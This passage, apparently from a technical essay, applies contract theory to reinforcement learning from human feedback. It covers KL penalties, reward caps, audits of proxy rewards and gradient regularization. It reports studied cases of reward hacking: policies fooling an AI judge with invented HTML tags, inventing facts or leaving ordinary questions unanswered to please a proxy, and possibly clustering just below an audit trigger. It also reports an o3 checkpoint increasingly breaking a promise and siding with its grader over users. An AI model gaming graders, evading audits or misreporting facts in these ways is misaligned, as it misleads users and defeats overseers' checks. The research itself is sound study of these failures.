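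The experiments support the cap more clearly than the threshold. As steering with uncapped rewards grew stronger, the reward kept rising, but GPT-4 judged the steered model to win or tie against the unsteered model less than 40% of the time. A tight cap prevented this decline. With a large cap, making the threshold too sharp reduced the average reward. Wang and colleagues leave tests in training to future work.

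Their theorem also assumes that the designer's reward model correctly measures what users want. Suppose response C only looks good and has a true value of 0. With a cap of 2 and β = 1, the threshold reward rewards only C. The probability of B, the only good response, then falls from 20% under π0 to 12%, whereas the original reward would have raised it to 27%. Exaggerating a reward also exaggerates its mistakes, and a cap limits this only if it is low enough.

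### Reward without true value behind it

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, use "rent" in another sense. They describe the policy as a firm and the proxy reward model as its regulator. Their rent is a response's proxy reward minus its true value, with both converted to a common scale in standard deviations. They take true value from the average of two larger reward models, a "gold" reward like the one Gao and colleagues used. Their capture index is

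1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

An index of 0 means the whole gain in proxy reward is real, 1 means none of it is, and anything above 1 means gold reward fell.

The experiments trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families. Each policy trained against a proxy built on its own family's base model and against one built on the other's. The two proxies agreed with the gold reward on the same share of held-out comparisons, 79.8%. Each combination had three runs of 600 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.005, with these results:

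| Policy | Proxy | Capture index | Share of added rent linked to length | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 22% | 420 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 30% | 847 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 14% | 308 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 22% | 553 |

Responses started at about 220 tokens. The length figures compare different runs' responses to the same prompt, so they show only correlation, and they overlap with the effects of formatting.

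The choice of β should depend on whether further training still adds true value, so a high capture index isn't necessarily a reason to weaken incentives. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards and a correlation of 0.5, the index is 0.5 at every β, yet true value keeps rising as β falls. The proxies in these experiments had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward, which would give an index of 0.29 in that example. In the first Qwen run with the Qwen proxy, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all later gains in proxy reward were spurious.

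Neither proxy could check facts, and the policies' behaviour followed the proxies' mistakes. The Qwen proxy overrated confident detail, and policies trained with it invented details 97% to 100% of the time on questions about laws, novels and companies that don't exist. Policies trained with the Llama proxy, which overrated displays of diligence, did so only 17% to 30% of the time, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer.

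Flattery is an example of an error that a proxy fails to penalise but does not reward. Agreeing with a user's wrong answer greatly reduced a response's gold reward but barely changed its proxy reward. Training left this behaviour about as common as before, as expected at the KL optimum for a quality unrelated to the reward.

### Whether anyone receives the rent

Wang, Du and colleagues measure deadweight loss as the fall in gold reward from its peak to the end of training. The loss was 0.067 standard deviations with a KL coefficient of 0.001, and at most 0.007 with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. This fits other evidence that a weak penalty allows more overoptimization, but the comparison is weak evidence because the run at 0.001 was exploratory and the two higher settings had one seed each. Even among the main runs at 0.005, the loss ranged from 0.00 to 0.10, and in simulations with no real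 loss the measure still averaged 0.02.

They conclude that rent-seeking is mostly a transfer under ordinary KL penalties, because the loss is small and the rent is large. But it isn't a transfer, since the policy can't spend its reward and the reward doesn't come out of the designer's resources. The rent they describe is measurement error, the amount by which the proxy overstates true value.

Wang, Du and colleagues' measure of rent differs from an agent's rent in contract theory. In the three-response example at β = 1, an agent paid 0, 1 and 2 kept a rent of 0.68 after his KL cost. If those payments equal the true values, their measure is zero. If C's true value is instead zero, their measure is 0.75, while the agent's rent is still 0.68.

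There is also no tradeoff between this kind of rent and distortion. The buyer had to give up output to reduce the agent's rent, whereas a designer who corrects an overstatement both reduces rent and gets better answers. For example, the average capture index fell from 0.42 when the proxies were trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 when they were trained on 80,000. Those figures come from choosing the highest-scoring of 64 sampled responses, without reinforcement learning.

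The word "rent" has a better basis in Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger's theory of rent-seeking, in which firms waste resources pursuing favours. A policy can similarly use up its divergence from π0 on changes that only raise the proxy reward. But the loss should then include improvements that never happened, which the fall from the peak doesn't measure. Training the Qwen policy directly on the gold reward raised its final gold score from 1.67 to 2.24, a difference of 0.57, while the measured deadweight loss with the Qwen proxy was only 0.03. Some of that difference may reflect overfitting to the gold reward, but independent judges also chose the resulting answers over the starting policy's 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the policy trained on the proxy. The harm from a bad proxy therefore seems much larger than "mostly a transfer" suggests.

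### Paying for better measurement

Checking responses does cost the designer something. Wang, Du and colleagues tested random audits, which replaced the proxy reward of some responses with their gold reward and fined those whose rent was above a set level. They kept the probability of an audit multiplied by the size of the fine constant. The results for the Qwen policy and proxy were these:

| Share audited | Relative fine | Win rate against starting policy | Capture index |
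|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |

In Gary Becker's economic model of crime, rare heavy fines and frequent light ones deter equally well if the expected fine is the same. Here frequent light fines worked better. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this partly to noise, since a few heavily fined responses can dominate an update. The policy is not risk-averse, but training is less reliable with rare, extreme rewards. More frequent audits also put more of the gold reward into training. With 5% of responses audited and no fines, the win rate was 68.0%, so the fines appear to account for most of the improvement at that audit rate.

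Raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits and gained half a point, less than the variation between runs. A designer who pays for each audit therefore faces a tradeoff between accuracy and spending on measurement, regardless of the reward the policy receives.

Audits aimed at suspicious responses did slightly better, with a win rate of 73.1%, but the share of responses audited rose from a planned 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the level that triggered an audit, much as taxpayers' incomes cluster just below a tax threshold. The excess was 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 7.5%, so this is only weak evidence that the policy had learned to avoid audits.

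A length penalty, which needs no audits, made the results worse. It cut the average response from 424 tokens to 152, lowered the win rate to 60.4% and raised the capture index to 0.60. Short trial runs had suggested that this penalty would keep responses near their original length, so it was probably too strong for the full run. Length also accounted for only about a fifth of the added rent in this combination, and for Qwen policies longer answers were slightly better by the gold reward. The penalty therefore removed some useful text and left most of the proxy's other errors in place.

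## Training without a KL penalty, and what penalties leave behind

Many developers of reasoning models now set β to zero. In theory, this makes the policy like a worker whose effort costs him nothing. In practice, policies trained this way often stay fairly close to π0.

### Who drops the penalty

*DAPO* omits the KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from where it started, so limiting that distance is unnecessary. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports that a standard algorithm with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty was enough to increase accuracy and response length. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), ablations in Open-Reasoner-Zero suggested that the penalty limited growth in response length. The survey also lists two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and still reported substantial gains.

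Ackermann and colleagues, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as models trained without a KL penalty, and say that Kimi's developers kept the penalty to stabilise training. Olmo's developers had used a KL coefficient (β) of 0.1 for the previous generation, OLMo 2 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

Direct comparisons mostly favour dropping the penalty, by small margins. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), removing it raised average accuracy by 2.4 points for one model and 1.9 for another. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO gained 0.6 points without the penalty, but the paper's own method did better with it. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a β of 0.001 left the model's ability intact, while a β of 0.1 lowered its score by more than five points. But in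 the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), even a β of 0.001 pulled the policy almost all the way back to π0 in the second stage of training, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME levelled off.

The formula for the KL optimum makes such an effect surprising. If π0 solves a problem 1% of the time, a policy that always solves it can have a divergence as low as log 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the solutions are. At β = 0.001 the penalty is then 0.005, against a gain in reward of 0.99. A penalty this weak should hardly change the best policy, so any harm probably comes from how it affects training. For example, when the sampled answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, the reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but the KL term still pulls the policy towards π0. A larger penalty can substantially change the best policy on hard problems. At β = 0.1, a solution with a probability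 of one in 100,000 under π0 has a probability of only 18% under the optimal policy.

The largest recent example is *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model directly from its pretrained state, with a KL penalty in the first stage and without one in the second. In the first stage, they needed to raise the very low probabilities of reasoning tokens, and they kept the penalty because small numerical differences between their training and text-generation software threatened to make training collapse. They then retrained the base model on shortened versions of its own correct solutions. This gave the second stage a strong starting point, and they thought a penalty would only restrict exploration.

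### Better measurement and stronger incentives

In contract theory, better measurement justifies stronger incentives. This supports dropping the KL penalty when the reward comes from an answer key and keeping it when the reward comes from a reward model. But Baker's rule, as applied to the KL penalty, sets β equal to the designer's loss per nat even when the reward is perfect, so a β of zero is right only if divergence also does the designer no harm. *DAPO* in effect makes both arguments, since it also chooses rule-based rewards over a reward model to avoid reward hacking.

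Ackermann and colleagues come close to a controlled test. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two graders. One was a rule that checked the answer. The other was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. They also tried gradient regularization, a penalty on how steeply reward changes with the model's parameters. The accuracies, in per cent, were these:

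| Grader | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When a rule scored the outputs, the KL penalty either did harm or made almost no difference. When a language model judged them, the larger policy collapsed without a penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies fool the judge by adding brackets and invented HTML tags. Contract theory predicts this pattern, but the models tested were small.

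In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) build the same principle into the reward and use no KL penalty. They assume the true rewards for a prompt differ from the proxy's by at most δ in total, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the gap between its reward and the best it could have earned. With the earlier rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for responses A, B and C, the best policy always gives C when δ is 1 or less. At δ = 2 it gives B 25% of the time, and at δ = 6 it gives A, B and C 17%, 33% and 50% of the time. In their experiments the true-value score peaked at 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO.

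Faulty verifiers weaken the case for strong incentives, since training also reinforces the errors that a verifier accepts. A KL penalty may offer little protection. Some methods do without an answer key and reward whichever answer is most common among the model's own samples. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out that a policy can earn this reward by changing only its final answer, which is penalized on just a few tokens, while changing its reasoning is penalized on many. If π0 gives the most common answer 40% of the time, always giving it adds only 0.92 nats of KL divergence. Even at β = 0.3, the best policy gives that answer 95% of the time, whether or not it is right. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies rewards for the model's own certainty and finds that a KL penalty with β = 0.005 slowed collapse only moderately.

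### Limits on speed

Without a KL penalty, several other features of training still restrain the policy, including clipping. *DAPO* lets a token's probability rise by a factor of up to 1.28 in each round of training, measured from the policy at the start of that round, so a token with a one-in-a-million chance could reach 50% in 54 rounds. Like a KL penalty with regular resets, clipping limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. A low learning rate has a similar effect.

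These limits only delay the extreme policy, whereas a penalty makes a moderate policy best. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that divergence from the reference policy grew gradually over training while reward rose steadily. Early stopping can turn a limit on how fast the policy changes into a limit on how far it moves from the reference, but the designer has to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues found that early stopping worked about as well as a KL penalty.

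Longer training can lower accuracy on hard questions even when the answer key is right. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without a penalty. Its accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy on the easiest questions rose from 87.0% to 87.9%.

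### Learning from its own samples

Training a policy only on its own responses can also limit forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty for GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, with dozens of settings for each method. As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on unrelated tests barely changed. Supervised models that reached the same level on the new task forgot much more, especially in mathematics.

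The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π0, π), measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image classifier, which is the figure Lambert cites, and 71% in the language models. This is the divergence that k3 in the loss penalises, with the arguments in the opposite order from the usual KL(π, π0). The usual version did almost as well in the classifier, at 93%. Changes in the model's weights predicted forgetting much less well.

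These results are good evidence that divergence can be a real loss to a designer, but they also suggest that the loss is small for the amount of divergence that reinforcement learning usually produces. Shenfeld and colleagues can't yet explain why divergence on one task damages performance on others, and they did not test the largest models.

Two more methods were tested to find out why GRPO moved the policy less. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other learned from good and bad answers written by others and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether training also punished wrong ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the reduced forgetting to training on the policy's own samples rather than to a KL penalty. It also finds that supervised training gets much of the benefit if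 the samples are regenerated for each pass through the data.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward and under certain conditions, training converges to the always-correct policy closest to π0. Suppose a verifier accepts B and C, which π0 gives 20% and 10% of the time. The closest always-correct policy gives B two-thirds of the time and C one-third, with a divergence of 1.20 nats from π0. Supervised training on C alone would produce a policy 2.30 nats away. In the image classifier, supervised training on the closest correct labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage comes from the policy that training reaches rather than from the algorithm.

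This limit works as a tie-breaking rule, like the convention that an indifferent agent takes the action the principal prefers. It isn't an incentive cost either, because the policy gives up no reward to stay close. If C earned 2 and B earned 1, the policy would end up always giving C, however far it had to move.

Ordinary gradient steps also don't break ties exactly as the theorem suggests. If each response has its own score, an accepted response's score rises in proportion to its current probability. When the policy reaches 99% accuracy, it gives B about 92% of the time and C about 7%. Further training keeps moving probability from C to B, which fits the entropy loss developers see in long runs.

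### A charge on steepness

Gradient regularization replaces the charge for distance with one for sensitivity. Ackermann and colleagues maximise

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the size of the charge. The gradient is large where a slight change in the parameters would change the reward a great deal.

Their argument assumes that similar responses have similar true values. If the proxy gives two similar responses very different rewards, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy reward produces many such pairs, and one on a broad plateau produces few, so the proxy should be more accurate on the plateau. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it applies to text only by analogy. In a run with regular resets of the reference policy,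 though, the reward model became more accurate as the gradient shrank.

The method adds little to training time. It estimates the extra term by computing a second gradient at slightly shifted parameters, which lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. It beat the KL penalty in all four rows of the GSM8K table. It also beat the KL penalty at all three model sizes on general instruction following, with GPT-4.1 Nano as judge. The margin was 1.6 points for the two smaller models. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the largest tested, the win rate was 59.2%, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with no penalty.

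Gradient regularization is an unusual incentive cost because the penalty can vanish at the extremes. In the three-response example, a policy that always gives C has the highest reward and a gradient of zero, so it remains the best policy at any γ. If C only looks good, the penalty does not rule it out. Gradient regularization therefore affects which peak a large model reaches, and how, more than it limits how strongly the model ends up optimizing the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it might favour a peak that is flat but wrong, though they saw no case of this.

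### Whether a charge outlasts training

A finished model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it keeps behaving as training left it, even though nobody computes its reward or deducts a penalty. A worker, by contrast, still dislikes effort after his employer stops paying him, so he stops working. In the earlier stopping example, a policy trained at λ = 0.0004 writes 505 tokens on an easy task. It still writes 505 if the length penalty is removed or if right answers stop earning reward, whereas an agent who bore the penalty himself would write more in the first case and nothing in the second. Likewise, a policy trained at β = 1 still gives C 37% of the time when no penalty applies.

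Turner (2022) argues more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which need not include any thought of reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, on this account it has no reason to press it, because pressing would train it to press buttons and distract it from collecting rubbish.

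Turner argues that although training selects for policies that earn high reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as getting rubbish into bins. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people mainly aim at other things. Turner doesn't rule out a model coming to value reward, but argues that this is not the default. If this argument is right, a length penalty teaches a model habits that lead to short answers without making it averse to tokens.

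The argument has two weak points when applied to language models. Turner had not yet analysed models that begin with pretraining, which exposes them to text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts. The reply about selection also fails when the reward doesn't match the intended task, because a policy that follows the grader then scores higher than one that does the task.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader. They used four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. For each test, they trained two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred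 double ones, while the other set reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should use different quotation marks.

Across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and European law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. Another test made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The share of runs in which it broke the promise was as follows:

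| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b whose training by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had led it to cheat on programming tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 shifted much less, by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

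The experiments don't directly contradict Turner, whose claim is about a model that would choose reward over finishing its task. In the promise test, breaking the promise both earns reward and finishes the task. The coding-style tests come closer to contradicting the claim, since the choice of quotation marks doesn't affect whether a program works. They suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to treat a grader's preferences as a guide to action. The evidence on how this tendency grows comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks.

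This matters for penalties because a model that follows its grader might not always keep a trained habit. For example, it might be brief only when it believes a grader is counting tokens. Højmark and colleagues did not test beliefs about whether a grader penalizes length or distance from a reference policy, but their method could.

### Effort settings

Some developers let users choose how much a model should write, as DeepSeek-AI does with its effort levels. Tang and colleagues gave their model several response modes in the third stage of training, with short answers for simple questions and longer reasoning for complex ones. A user who changes such a setting selects among behaviors the model learned in training. No penalty applies to the model at any setting, but the user may pay for the tokens.

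The choice is useful because a user often knows better than the developer what an answer is worth. If a right answer is worth v and each token costs c, the best penalty per token is λ = c/v when a right answer earns a reward of 1. If λ is 0.0004 for one user, it is 0.0002 for another who values the answer twice as much. In the stopping example, the first user should want 505 tokens on the easy task and 446 on the hard one, while the second should want 644 and 1,833, so no single penalty fixed in training would suit both.

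A spending limit is a cruder tool. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that users complain of wasting tokens on responses that hit a limit before they finish. They also describe experiments by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen on dividing a budget among the tasks in a project. In one version, a language model divided the budget itself. In the other, the model estimated how the quality of each task would rise with spending, and a conventional algorithm divided the budget. The second version preserved more of the quality of an unlimited run, and its advantage grew as the budget shrank from 80% to 30% of what that run had used. In early tests, models could predict what different tasks would need but did not reliably turn those predictions into the best allocation.
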